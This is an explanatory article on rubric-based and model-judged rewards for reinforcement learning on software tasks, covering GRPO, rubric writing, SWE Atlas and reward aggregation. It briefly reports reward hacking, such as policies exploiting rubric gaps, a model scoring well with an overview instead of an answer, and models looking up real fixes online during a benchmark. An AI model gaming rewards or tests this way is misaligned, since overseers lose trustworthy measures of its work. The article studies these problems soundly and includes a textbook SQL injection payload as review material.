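# Rubric-based and model-judged rewards for software tasks without a ground-truth check

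## Rewards for software work that no test can grade

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts a task, the attempt is scored, and an optimiser adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. On programming tasks, the score usually comes from running the program against tests. Much software work can't be tested this way, including code review comments, documentation and replies to customers. For this work, developers can have a second language model score each attempt against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, and train the first model on that score.

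### The training loop

In the field's vocabulary the model in training is the *policy*. One turn of the loop goes like this:

1. Draw a task from a dataset, for instance a bug report together with the repository it concerns.
2. Have the policy attempt the task several times. Each complete attempt, including every file the policy opens and every command it runs along the way, is one *rollout*. The policy picks its words partly at random, so the rollouts differ.
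3. Give each rollout a number, the *reward*.
4. Adjust the policy's weights slightly, so that the words and actions in the better rollouts become more probable and those in the worse ones less so. Then draw another task.

Step 4 uses only the numerical score. If a rollout scored well for a bad reason, the update reinforces the behavior that earned the score along with everything else in the rollout.

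A reward of 0.6 is poor on an easy task but may be the policy's best result yet on a very hard one. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, therefore compares each rollout only with the other rollouts on the same task. It subtracts the group's average reward from the rollout's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. For example, if one of four attempts earns 1 and the others earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the successful rollout gets +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. This value, called the *advantage*, applies to every token of the rollout. In the DeepSeekMath run, each group had 64 answers. To limit changes to the policy, GRPO clips how much one update can gain by changing a token's probability and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.

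Under GRPO, if every rollout in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the task contributes no learning signal. *RePO* (2025), a later variant, aims to address this weakness. A grader that gives every rollout seven out of ten is therefore useless, while one that overrates every rollout by the same amount does little harm.

### Why coding became the model case

Executable verification means grading by running something. With unit tests, which are small programs that feed an input to the code and compare the result with the expected output, the usual rule is all or nothing: the reward is 1 if the program gives the right output on every test and 0 otherwise. The whole thing takes very little code. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), has a teaching version of a couple of dozen lines. It writes the candidate program and the tests into a temporary folder, runs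 them, and returns 1.0 if the test run exits cleanly and 0.0 if it fails or takes longer than three seconds. (A real one also needs a hardened sandbox, since it runs whatever the policy wrote.)

Running tests takes little compute for small programs and gives the same result each time, and any program that behaves correctly can earn the reward, even if it looks nothing like the reference solution. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 50 papers and recommends execution as the main reward for code generation, program repair and issue resolution wherever tests are available, with other signals only in support. Fixed checks are also harder to exploit than a learned scoring model. Wolfe explains in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that this is much of the reason developers could run reinforcement learning for longer and on more data without it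 going wrong.

The best-known demonstration is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), its developers used only rule-based rewards, which were based on matching known answers, executing code and checking the output format. The model reasoned well, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists poor readability and language mixing among its faults. For the successor model, the developers added a language-consistency rule and, in a later stage, learned preference rewards for qualities that no rule captured.

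Tests can also be faulty. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) states that a pass-or-fail reward is reliable only when the test suite is complete and its expected outputs are right. Real suites often don't meet that condition. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks in the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro and estimated that about 30% were broken. Some tests required implementation details that the task never mentioned, and others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. A training set that takes its tasks from repository history in the same way would presumably have the same faults. A more careful engineer could repair those tests, but there are harder cases where more careful testing wouldn't help, or wouldn't help enough.

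### Three ways to lack a check

Some software work, such as reviewing code or explaining a codebase, produces written English that can't be run. Suppose a programmer proposes a change that stores each user's permissions in memory for an hour to save database queries. All the tests pass, but a good reviewer points out that when an administrator revokes somebody's access, that person will now keep it for up to an hour. The project's tests grade the code under review and can't measure the quality of that comment. Explanations present the same problem. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) includes a task to explain why an email application sometimes routes replies to the wrong user. A model can run the application to find out, but it submits a written explanation. A developer can build an indirect check, for example by planting a known bug and seeing whether the review mentions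 it, but something still has to read the review to decide whether it does.

For other tasks, running the code checks only part of what matters. Refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing its behaviour, is the clearest example. If the task is to merge three copies of a date-parsing routine into one, a policy could pass every existing test by adding a fourth, shared routine and leaving the three old ones in place, or by submitting an empty patch, because neither changes the code's behaviour.

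Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, measured what such tests miss. They took tasks from four benchmarks, deleted the bodies of the relevant functions, and had an AI agent rewrite them, keeping only rewrites that passed the existing tests. Then they had the agent solve the benchmark's original issue twice, starting once from the human code and once from its own rewrite. Across four models and four benchmarks, the agent solved fewer issues when starting from agent code in 12 of the 16 pairings, by as much as 13.1 percentage points. The average drop was 8.2 points on refactoring tasks and 4.1 on bug fixes.

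The refactoring figure is uncertain because it rests on 70 tasks with a single run per condition, and one of the four models, GPT-5, did slightly better on agent code there. The overall direction looks firmer, since human code led to the better outcome in 64% of the 454 cases where the two versions produced different outcomes. Perhaps the most useful result is that standard measures of code complexity, which a program can compute, mostly failed to explain the difference. Subtle changes in input validation and error handling explained it better. This makes it hard to fix executable verification just by adding a complexity score to the tests.

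Human reviewers also find problems that tests miss. For *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written patches without telling them who wrote what. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests. Some objections concerned style and project standards, but others were that the patch broke other code or did not fix the problem, so the tests had missed functional failures too. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, and the newest model was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so the result does not estimate the rejection rate for current models.

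As a control, METR also showed the maintainers human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, and METR adjusted its results for this. The result matters for reward design because it shows that experts disagree about the code quality a grader is meant to measure.

The remaining difficulty is that many different answers can be right. Documentation is the standard case, and the traditional fix was to compare the model's text with a reference text. Masud and colleagues describe several systems that did this with BLEU, a score based on how many short word sequences two texts share. Suppose a function's reference description is "Returns the user's open invoices, newest first." A policy that writes "Lists unpaid bills for an account in reverse date order" is correct but shares almost no wording with the reference, so it would score far below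 the wrong description "Returns the user's open invoices, oldest first," which differs from the reference by one word. Masud and colleagues concede that these rewards capture textual overlap more directly than meaning, though they still recommend similarity as the primary reward for the task. The invoice example suggests that this recommendation is weak when a capable model is available to read the text.

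Business correspondence can also have more than one acceptable reply, and the stakes are higher. If a customer writes that the company has charged them twice, one acceptable reply apologises and confirms a refund, while another asks for the invoice number first. A reply is unacceptable if, for example, it promises a refund that company policy forbids, but a fluent reply can do that and still sound very much like the reference answer.

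These difficulties overlap, of course. Documentation usually has many right answers and nothing to run.

### Judges, rubrics and criteria

All of these tasks need a grader that can read, such as a *judge*, a language model that grades outputs. In the simplest setup, the developer gives the judge the task and one rollout and asks for a score from 1 to 10. The judge then has to decide again for every rollout what makes an answer good.

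A *rubric* settles that in advance. It is a list of written criteria, usually with weights, and each *criterion* is one item that the judge normally answers with "met" or "not met". For the review of the permissions change, a rubric might read:

- The comment states that revoked permissions stay active until the stored copy expires (weight 5).
- The comment identifies the code that sets the one-hour limit (weight 2).
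- The comment proposes a workable remedy, such as clearing the stored copy whenever permissions change (weight 2).
- The comment reports no problem that the change does not have (weight 3).

A review that meets only the first and last items earns 8 of 12 points, and a developer can see which items lost the other 4, which an overall mark of 7 out of 10 would not show. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls the overall mark *holistic* and a list of yes-or-no items *atomic*. It places *analytic* rubrics between the two; these score several broad dimensions, such as clarity or completeness, separately.

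Unit tests fit the same scheme. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rubrics as Rewards* that a test-based reward is a rubric with one criterion, checked by a program instead of a judge. A developer can combine the two, using tests for behaviour and a judge for the rest.

Two papers suggest that scoring a response against a list of specific items works better than giving it one overall mark. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, observed that language models classify more accurately when the question is narrow ("does this text contain an apology?") than when they must rate a response against a long policy. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares the two methods more directly. In separate runs, a small model was trained on a larger model's overall scores from 0 to 100, and on its scores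 for each item of a checklist specific to the instruction. On InFoBench, a test of following detailed instructions, the small model scored 78.1 before training, 76.1 after training on overall scores, and 84.1 after training on checklist scores.

That is encouraging evidence for checklists, but the judge does not account for all of the gain, because the checklist run also used small programs to verify items that code can check, such as the presence of a keyword. A conventional reward model scored 83.5 on the same benchmark, although it lowered the score on another benchmark where checklists raised it. The experiment also used general instructions, so it applies to code review or documentation only by analogy.

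A rubric can also miss flaws that nobody anticipated, which a judge giving an overall mark might notice, at least in principle. A judge that sticks to a rubric gives no credit or penalty for anything the rubric leaves out, and models tend to learn to exploit such omissions during training, which is one form of reward hacking.

### From constitutions to rubric rewards

The technique grew out of safety training for chatbots. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of the early 2020s, typically used tens of thousands of human preference labels, too many for anyone to read through and work out their combined effect. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced the labels for harmlessness with about ten written principles. A model read pairs of responses and chose the better one according to a principle, those choices trained a preference model,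 and the preference model supplied the reward. Mu and colleagues at OpenAI thought such principles were too broad because they left the model to decide what counted as harmful. They also had trouble with human labels. When ranking replies to people who mentioned self-harm, some annotators favoured those with a US hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries. Correcting such a problem can mean collecting new labels, whereas a written rule only needs an edit. So they broke the policy into yes-or-no propositions, had a language model estimate the probability that each was true, and added a weighted sum of the results directly to the reward. The approach depended heavily on a capable grader. Average accuracy on the propositions was 44% for the smallest model they tried and 94% for the largest.

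Rubrics for individual tasks became prominent through benchmarks. For HealthBench (2025), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 medical conversations, by Chen and colleagues' count. From mid-2025 researchers began using such lists as training rewards, in the checklist experiment on general instructions and in Gunjal and colleagues' work in medicine and science. Developers of coding models then adopted the approach. In *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), rule-based rewards cover test outcomes and tool misuse, while a judge with a rubric grades how the policy carried out a repair, including whether it reproduced the fault first and verified the fix afterwards. The developers wrote the rubric by reviewing failed attempts by hand. Their base model did not apply it strictly, so they used reinforcement learning to train the judge as well.

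## Writing the rubric

The KAT-Coder rubric grades how an agent goes about a repair, so the same criteria can apply to many different bugs. Code review needs criteria written for each task, because what a good review contains depends on what is wrong with the change.

Suppose a programmer at an online shop opens a pull request, which is a proposed change that colleagues review before it joins the codebase. It rewrites the function that looks up a customer's orders:

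```diff
 def find_orders(db, user, status):
-    if user is None:
-        return []
-    query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE user_id = ? AND status = ?"
-    return db.execute(query, (user.id, status))
+    query = ("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE user_id = " + str(user.id)
+             + " AND status = '" + status + "'")
+    return db.execute(query)
```

The old version sent `status` to the database separately from the query text. The new version puts `status` directly into the query text, and `status` comes from the page's web address, where a visitor can type anything. Typing `' OR '1'='1` makes the database return every customer's orders, an attack known as SQL injection. The pull request also removes the null check, the two lines that returned an empty list when the visitor had not logged in, so the function now crashes for those visitors.

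The policy's task is to review this pull request. A rubric for the review could have five criteria:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Names the injection and its line | +3 |
| Names the missing null check and when it crashes | +3 |
| Proposes a working fix for the injection | +2 |
| States severity | +1 |
| Reports a defect that is not there | −3 |

A perfect review scores 9 points. Reporting a false defect loses points because otherwise a policy could list every possible fault and get full credit for the two real ones.

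### Where the criteria come from

Whoever writes such a rubric has to know about the injection and the null check, so the rubric is close to an answer key. Writing one is easy for a few lines of Python. It takes expertise for longer tasks like those in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), which describes a benchmark of 100 coding tasks whose median reference solution changes 471 lines. Experts can also add requirements that aren't stated in the task. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), another coding benchmark, builds on criteria from open-source maintainers, who know what they would refuse to merge.

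A cheaper way to write a rubric is to give a model the task and a good answer, and have it turn the answer into criteria. For code review, the good answer could be the comments human reviewers left on the original pull request.

Gunjal and colleagues generated rubrics from reference answers in medicine and science, and tested how much a rubric's source matters. They trained the same small model on about 3,500 medical conversations with rubrics from different sources, then scored it on held-out HealthBench conversations. It scored 34.8% with physicians' rubrics, 35.9% with rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers, and 32.0% with rubrics that a model wrote without them. The difference between the first two scores could easily be noise, so a model working from a reference answer seems able to replace an expert in writing the rubric, at least where good reference answers exist.

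The 32.0% is only 0.3 points above the 31.7% the model reached when trained with a judge that had no rubric and marked each response out of ten by comparing it with the reference answer. That makes the result less impressive than Gunjal and colleagues suggest when they write that even their weakest rubric method significantly beat the alternatives without rubrics.

A reference answer can also have too little detail to support a rubric. One of their chemistry questions asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and the reference answer is a single sentence in favour of ethanol. The generated rubric has seven criteria, so the model must have supplied most of them from its own knowledge. The question also contains the word "immulcifiers", apparently a garbled "emulsifiers", and one of the more heavily weighted criteria requires the response to explain what immulcifiers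 do, a mistake a human author would probably have caught.

When no reference answer exists, the model in *Compute as Teacher* (2025) synthesises one and then generates yes-or-no criteria from it. Any mistake in the synthesised answer presumably ends up in the criteria too.

The cheapest source is the task alone. A model that sees only the pull request has to spot the injection before it can write a criterion about it, so it will tend to overlook the same defects as a policy of similar ability. (An agent that explores the repository first has more to go on.)

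The KAT-Coder developers drew on past failures instead. Chen and colleagues call criteria that come from a model's own outputs *behaviour-grounded*. Such criteria are realistic, since some model made each mistake, but they can't cover a mistake that nobody has seen yet.

### What a judge can grade

For SWE Atlas, the benchmark with the misrouted-email question, Raghavendra and colleagues had experts follow three rules. Each criterion should be specific, leaving little room for interpretation; atomic, testing one thing; and self-contained, so that a judge can apply it without outside knowledge.

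Raghavendra and colleagues have a question about k6, a tool for load-testing websites, with the criterion "Explains that zero connecting/TLS time on subsequent requests indicates connection reuse". A judge needs no knowledge of k6 to check an answer against this, because the criterion states the fact. Other criteria are looser. One for a question about Grafana, a monitoring system, is "Reports how the scheduler decides what to work on next". It lists some examples of things to mention but doesn't state how the scheduler decides. A judge that applies the wording literally could mark the criterion as met by an answer that gets the scheduler wrong, since that answer still reports how it decides.

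The "States severity" criterion in the code-review rubric has the same weakness, because a review that calls the injection a minor issue would satisfy it. "States that the injection must block the merge" would be harder to satisfy by accident.

A criterion is also easier to grade if it names a file, a line or a behaviour. "The review shows an understanding of security" leaves the judge to decide what understanding looks like, whereas a judge can compare "names the injection and its line" with the diff. Strictly, that second criterion breaks the rule about testing one thing, because a review could name the injection but point to the wrong line. SWE Atlas instructs its judge to fail the whole criterion if any part of it fails. If the criterion were split in two, a vague remark that the query looks unsafe might earn some of the points. Keeping the two parts together seems defensible here, since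 a programmer can't do much with a warning that has no location.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* gives a reason to prefer narrow, objective criteria in training. Rewarding a bad response often harms reinforcement learning more than failing to reward a good one, and a grader is more likely to reward a bad response when the criterion is vague.

Some evidence suggests that judges can apply criteria of this kind consistently. Raghavendra and colleagues compared human verdicts with those of their judge, Claude Opus 4.5, on 200 gradings. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when two graders always agree, was 0.88. When the judge graded the same 30 answers five times, its verdict stayed the same on 99.2% of the items. The researchers credit the narrow criteria for the agreement between judges, which is plausible, but they didn't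 test vaguer criteria for comparison.

### Criteria that reject good answers

A criterion can also be too specific. Suppose the author replaces "proposes a working fix" with "recommends `?` placeholders". A review that suggests using the project's query builder or accepting only a fixed list of statuses loses two points, even though either fix would stop the attack. In training, the policy also learns to recommend placeholders whether or not they suit the project.

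At least one criterion in SWE Atlas is debatable. A task asks for tests of k6, and a mandatory criterion requires that a certain count "is asserted using assert.Equal". The same testing library also has `require.Equal`, which makes the same comparison but stops the test immediately if the comparison fails. A test that used it would catch the bug just as well but fail the criterion as worded. However, the task did tell the agent to follow existing test patterns.

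Human review catches some flawed criteria. Three experts audited every SWE Atlas task, and Raghavendra and colleagues removed criteria that at least two of the experts marked as invalid, over-prescriptive or ambiguous. The instructions to the judge also help. If a criterion mentions a shared package "such as" one at a particular path, the judge must treat the path as an example and accept another sensible location.

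Pigott's approach is more demanding and probably better. Nearly half of the tasks come with control patches, some valid alternatives to the reference solution and others lazy or adversarial, and the grader has to classify them correctly before release. The same method would work for a review rubric. An author could write a good review that recommends the query builder and a bad one that only sounds alarmed, then check that the good one scores higher. For tasks that can run, Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* has an agent read the submitted solution and write behavioural tests to fit it, following an expert's recipe, so the solution doesn't need to match names chosen in advance.

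### Setting the points

Authors mostly choose the points by judgement. Gunjal and colleagues had a model label each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and assigned weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 by hand. (A pitfall is a likely mistake, and avoiding it earns the points.)

The exact weights may not matter much, and in one experiment they mattered less than the choice of criteria. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels, the trained model scored 38.8% on HealthBench, against 37.2% with the labels. When they kept only the essential criteria, the score fell to 34.9%.

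Negative points are riskier. In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a medical model with and without penalties, and it scored 63.2 on HealthBench with them and 66.2 without. They attribute the difference to the judge being less accurate on negative criteria, so they used only positive weights in their own rubrics. The false-defect criterion could have the same problem, but a code-review rubric can hardly do without one.

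A weighted sum also lets a review earn 4 points out of 9 for naming the null check and stating a severity, even if it misses the injection vulnerability that exposes every customer's orders. Some benchmarks therefore add blocking criteria. Under Cognition's scoring, a solution that fails one gets zero, whatever else it does well. Pigott also combines partial credit with must-pass items.

### SWE Atlas

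SWE Atlas, from the data company Scale AI, is stricter still. It is also the fullest public example of expert rubrics for software work that tests can't grade alone. It has 284 tasks from 18 open-source repositories, in three parts:

| Part | Tasks | Criteria per task (average) | Checks besides the rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codebase questions | 124 | 10.5 | The agent must leave the code unchanged |
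| Test writing | 90 | 17.1 | The new tests must pass on working code and fail on broken code |
| Refactoring | 70 | 17.4 | Existing and hidden tests must pass |

Professional engineers wrote the tasks, usually leaving the request a little vague, as a colleague might. They also wrote the rubrics and a reference solution that passes every check. A separate quality team reviewed each task before the three-expert audit.

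The refactoring rubrics show what tests leave out. In one task, the agent has to move the code that deletes a customer's web domain out of a controller and into a function of its own. Raghavendra and colleagues publish part of the rubric, including these items:

- "Creates delete_custom_domain(domain: CustomDomain) function in app/custom_domain_utils.py" (code maintainability)
- "Sets pending_deletion flag to True in delete_custom_domain" (code maintainability)
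- "Removes all 4 unused imports from the domain detail controller" (artifact cleanup)
- "Removes the domain deletion functionality entirely instead of extracting it" (anti-pattern)

The anti-pattern item is negative, so the task fails if the judge finds that the description fits. No ordinary test would detect leftover imports. Requiring the exact function name and path is fair only if the agent knew them in advance. The prompt on the benchmark's website mentions neither, though 64% of the refactoring tasks come with a specification of the names the new code must use.

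Some rubric items don't need a judge. In one refactoring rubric, the judge decides from the diff whether the change introduces a compilation error, which a compiler could check in seconds.

For test writing, the programmatic check is a small mutation test. The task's author replaces the body of the function under test with a stub that does nothing useful. Good tests should pass on the original and fail on the stub. In one task the stub always returned 0, and GPT-5.4 wrote a test for a scenario in which 0 was the correct result, so the test passed on the stub. The rubric covers what the mutation test can't check, such as whether the agent tested every scenario in the request. A language model also checks that the agent's list of new tests is accurate.

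*Can Coding Agents Become Engineers?* (Siegel, 2026) defines its headline score as the share of tasks "where every rubric item is satisfied". This is accurate for the codebase questions, but for test writing and refactoring, the agent only has to satisfy the mandatory items and pass the programmatic checks. Nice-to-have items, such as documentation in a refactoring, don't affect the score.

This rule is so severe that an agent with an independent 95% chance of meeting each criterion would meet all ten or eleven criteria of a typical codebase question less than 60% of the time. On the misrouted-email question, GPT-5.4 ran the application and reproduced the fault, but failed because it never tried an address that matched no contact. Sonnet 4.6, which met 67% of the rubric, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which met 33%, also failed. The rule suits a benchmark meant to measure whether an engineer could rely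 on the work, but it gives all three answers the same result. It also means that a single over-specified criterion can fail a good solution.

The models that Raghavendra and colleagues compared passed the tests on 60–80% of refactoring tasks, but they met the rubric's mandatory criteria about 15 to 40 percentage points less often. In a typical failure, Sonnet 4.6 had to replace a pair of methods in k6 and delete the old ones, but it added the new method without deleting the old ones.

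Raghavendra and colleagues published the first scores on March 4, 2026, for codebase questions only, and a full set for all three parts followed in May. The leaders have changed since:

| Part | Early leader | Latest leader |
|---|---|---|
| Codebase questions | Claude Opus 4.6, 31.5% (March 2026) | Claude Opus 5, 63.2% (December 2026) |
| Test writing | GPT-5.4, 44.4% (May 2026) | Claude Fable 5.1, 67.0% (November 2026) |
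| Refactoring | Claude Opus 4.7, 48.6% (May 2026) | Claude Fable 5, 54.8% (June 2026) |

The margins of error are mostly 5 to 9 points, so the gain on codebase questions is solid, but the gain on refactoring could be chance. The test-writing scores aren't quite comparable over time. Raghavendra and colleagues changed the dataset in July 2026 because models such as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had started looking up the real fixes online. Models also don't solve tasks consistently. In the May results, GPT-5.4 solved 43.5% of all tasks on an average attempt, but only 29.2% on all three attempts.

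SWE Atlas is a benchmark, and its developers ask others not to optimise for it. Its 284 tasks would also be very few to train on.

### Generating rubrics by the thousand

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* presents a dataset in which a 72-billion-parameter model wrote checklists for 130,000 instructions from real chatbot users. The researchers tried two methods. In the direct method, the model reads the instruction and writes a checklist. In the candidate-based method, it also sees several responses of varying quality from smaller models and lists the ways a response could fail. It then gives each item a weight from 0 to 100.

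The candidate-based method would start with a few mediocre reviews of the pull request. One might miss the null check and another might report a time zone problem that doesn't exist, and each failure would suggest a criterion.

The researchers rated both kinds of checklist by hand for 50 instructions. They preferred the candidate-based one 56% of the time and the direct one 38% of the time. The largest difference was in whether each item tested a single thing (90% against 68%). It's less clear that looking at failures makes a checklist more complete, because the human ratings favoured the candidate-based lists on this point but GPT-4o, which rated 500 pairs, favoured the direct ones. Training on candidate-based checklists worked modestly better. On FollowBench, a test of instructions with several constraints, the model satisfied every constraint 75.3% of the time after training on them, against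 72.8% with direct checklists and 71.4% before training. The two methods tied on InFoBench.

Small programs checked some of the items because judges are bad at questions such as whether a text contains the letter R at least three times. The researchers scored each program's verdict as 0 or 100 and averaged it with the judge's score. A response could therefore fail an exact check and still get up to half the credit for that item, which seems odd for a check chosen because it is exact.

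Removing the programs lowered the FollowBench result from 75.3% to 73.8% in the main experiment, but raised it from 51.7% to 55.3% when training started from a model without instruction tuning. The case for programs looks stronger on software, though the paper didn't test it, because many criteria in SWE Atlas concern where a file sits or whether an import is gone, and a few lines of code can check either.

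In early runs, the model sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself and still scored well on the checklist. The researchers then added the same criterion to every checklist, with the maximum weight, requiring the response to address the request directly, without padding, and in a fitting tone.

Li and colleagues went further with RubricHub, a set of about 110,000 automatically generated rubrics. Their method has three stages:

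1. A model writes criteria while looking at the question, a sample response and a list of principles for good rubrics. The response keeps the criteria from becoming generic.
2. Several different models do the same, and one model merges the results, removing duplicates and conflicts. This is meant to compensate for any single model's blind spots.
3. A model compares two of the best responses, looks for what makes an excellent answer exceptional, and adds criteria for it. Without this stage, strong models would get nearly full marks on everything and have little left to learn from.

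Li and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on rubrics from a single prompt to GPT-5.1, and it scored 60.9 on HealthBench. Adding their stages one at a time raised the score to 63.8, 65.0 and then 66.2. They also regenerated the rubrics for Gunjal and colleagues' medical questions, which raised the trained model's score from 47.7 to 62.1. Much of this larger gain may come from using newer models to write the rubrics, given how well the single prompt did. HealthBench is itself a rubric-based test, so a model that learns to satisfy long medical checklists has some advantage on it.

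RubricHub covers medicine, science, writing, chat and general instructions, but has no section on software. The third stage would need the most care in code review. Li and colleagues illustrate it with a criterion that starts as whether code is correct and becomes whether it handles an edge case in linear time. The best answers may have done that, but the task didn't necessarily require it. Two excellent reviews of the shop's pull request might both happen to recommend a new test for logged-out visitors. A criterion for that would separate them from the rest, but it would also penalise a review that found both defects, fixed the injection and stopped there.

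## Turning a judge's verdicts into a reward

The rubric for the shop's pull request lists what a good review contains, but GRPO needs a numerical reward for each review the policy writes. A judge decides which of the five criteria each review meets, and a small program combines the verdicts into that reward.

### What the judge reads

The judge's prompt contains the task, the policy's output and the criteria. For the pull request, these are the diff, one review and some or all of the rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) publish their instructions for judging medical and science answers. The judge must give a short explanation and a true-or-false verdict for each criterion. A criterion with several requirements fails if any of them is not met, as in SWE Atlas.

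For negative criteria, the judge needs a separate instruction to report whether the thing described is present, even when that thing is bad. A careful review should get "false" on "Reports a defect that is not there", and the program then turns that "false" into credit. If the judge answers "true" because the review is good, the program will penalize the good review. *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for rubric grading, has a similar rule in its default prompt.

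Developers can send the judge the criteria one at a time or all together, which for four reviews and five criteria means 20 calls or four. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, compared the two methods on medical and science questions. They trained two small policies with two judges, one of 3 billion parameters and one of 20 billion, and had a larger model grade the results. Separate calls produced the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons, mostly by less than two points.

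Reading the whole rubric at once hurt the 3-billion-parameter judge most. It marked more criteria as met, especially those in the early and middle parts of the list, while the larger judge's verdicts changed much less. Mahmoud and colleagues, who put all the criteria in one call, found on a medical sample that grading each criterion alone changed agreement with human experts by less than 1.5 points. So a capable judge can probably handle five criteria in one call, while a small one is safer with separate calls.

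Zhang and colleagues also varied whether the judge gave its verdict before or after its explanation. In 12 of 16 comparisons, the policy did best when the verdict came first, which is surprising because language models often answer better after reasoning. One explanation they offer is that a weak judge writes an inaccurate critique and then bases its verdict on it. Consistent with this explanation, the benefit was largest with the smaller judge.

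### From verdicts to advantages

Mahmoud and colleagues use this formula for the reward:

> R = (P + N) / W

- P is the total weight of the positive criteria that the response meets.
- N is the total weight of the negative criteria that it avoids, ignoring the minus signs.
- W is the total weight of all the criteria, again ignoring the minus signs.

The code-review weights are 3, 3, 2, 1 and −3, so W is 12. Suppose the policy writes four reviews of the pull request:

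| Review | Points earned | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A names and fixes the injection and states its severity, but misses the null check | 3 + 0 + 2 + 1 + 3 = 9 | 0.75 | +0.23 |
| B meets all four positive criteria, but invents a defect | 3 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 9 | 0.75 | +0.23 |
| C is empty | 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 3 = 3 | 0.25 | −1.61 |
| D is perfect | 3 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 3 = 12 | 1.00 | +1.15 |

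The average reward is 0.6875 and the population standard deviation is about 0.272, which gives the advantages in the last column. (Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation, 0.0001 in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), so that a group of identical rewards doesn't cause a division by zero.)

Review C gets 0.25 because it is empty and so avoids the penalty. GRPO only compares reviews within the group, and C still ranks last. Because C contains little more than the end-of-text token, the update makes the model less likely to stop immediately.

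B is more worrying because its advantage is positive, so the update also reinforces the sentences about the invented defect. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) points out that the optimiser gets no separate signal for each criterion. The policy can learn to stop inventing defects only from comparisons across many reviews, in which reviews without invented defects score higher on average.

Another common formula, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes as standard, subtracts penalties from the positive points, divides by the sum of the positive weights alone, and clips the result to between 0 and 1. A and B now earn 0.67, C earns 0 and D earns 1. The advantages stay the same because GRPO removes any constant shift or change of scale.

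Clipping can remove the penalty for inventing a defect, though. A review that finds no real defects and invents one would score −0.33, but clipping raises this to 0, the same score as an empty review. The formula with absolute weights gives the empty review 0.25 and the review with the invented defect 0. That seems better for code review, where a policy that finds no real defects should at least learn not to invent any.

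### One wrong verdict

Now suppose the judge wrongly credits A with naming the missing null check, perhaps because A recommends "more careful handling of inputs". A's reward rises to 1.0, the average rises to 0.75, and all four advantages change:

| Review | Correct verdicts | One wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.23 | +0.82 |
| B | +0.23 | 0 |
| C | −1.61 | −1.63 |
| D | +1.15 | +0.82 |

A now ties with D, so the reward does not favor the review that found the second defect. B also found it but now contributes nothing to the update. Random mistakes of this kind should partly cancel over many reviews. A judge that always accepts vague remarks about inputs is a bigger problem, because the policy can learn to write them.

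Dividing by the standard deviation can also cancel the weights. If three reviews are perfect and the fourth fails only to state the severity, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.92. The fourth review's advantage is −1.73, and it would still be −1.73 if that review had missed the injection instead. The weights affect the advantages only when the reviews in a group differ in more than one way.

Ties such as the one between A and B are common with yes-or-no verdicts. Five verdicts can combine in 32 ways, but with these weights they produce only 13 different rewards. Zhang and colleagues had the judge rate each criterion from 0 to 10 instead. The ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight settings. The resulting policy did better in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with the larger judge.

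Ratings weren't consistently more accurate than yes-or-no verdicts, and the larger judge was slightly less accurate with ratings. Their finer distinctions apparently helped training enough to make up for that. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, so the results are a reason to try ratings but hardly one to abandon yes-or-no criteria.

### One overall mark informed by the rubric

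A developer can also let the judge weigh the criteria itself instead of adding up its verdicts. Gunjal and colleagues compared the two methods in the main experiment of *Rubrics as Rewards*. They assembled about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, each with a reference answer. GPT-4o used those answers to write the medical rubrics, and o3-mini used them to write the science rubrics. The rubrics had 7.5 criteria on average. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, made 16 attempts at each question, and GPT-4o-mini judged them.

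With *explicit* aggregation, the judge gave a verdict on each criterion and a program computed the weighted sum. With *implicit* aggregation, the judge read the response and the whole rubric, including labels such as "essential" and "optional", and gave one mark from 1 to 10. The researchers compared both with three simpler rewards:

- a mark from 1 to 10 with neither a rubric nor a reference answer
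- a mark from 1 to 10 for how well the response compared with the reference answer
- a weighted sum over the same four generic criteria for every question, such as being concise and free of errors

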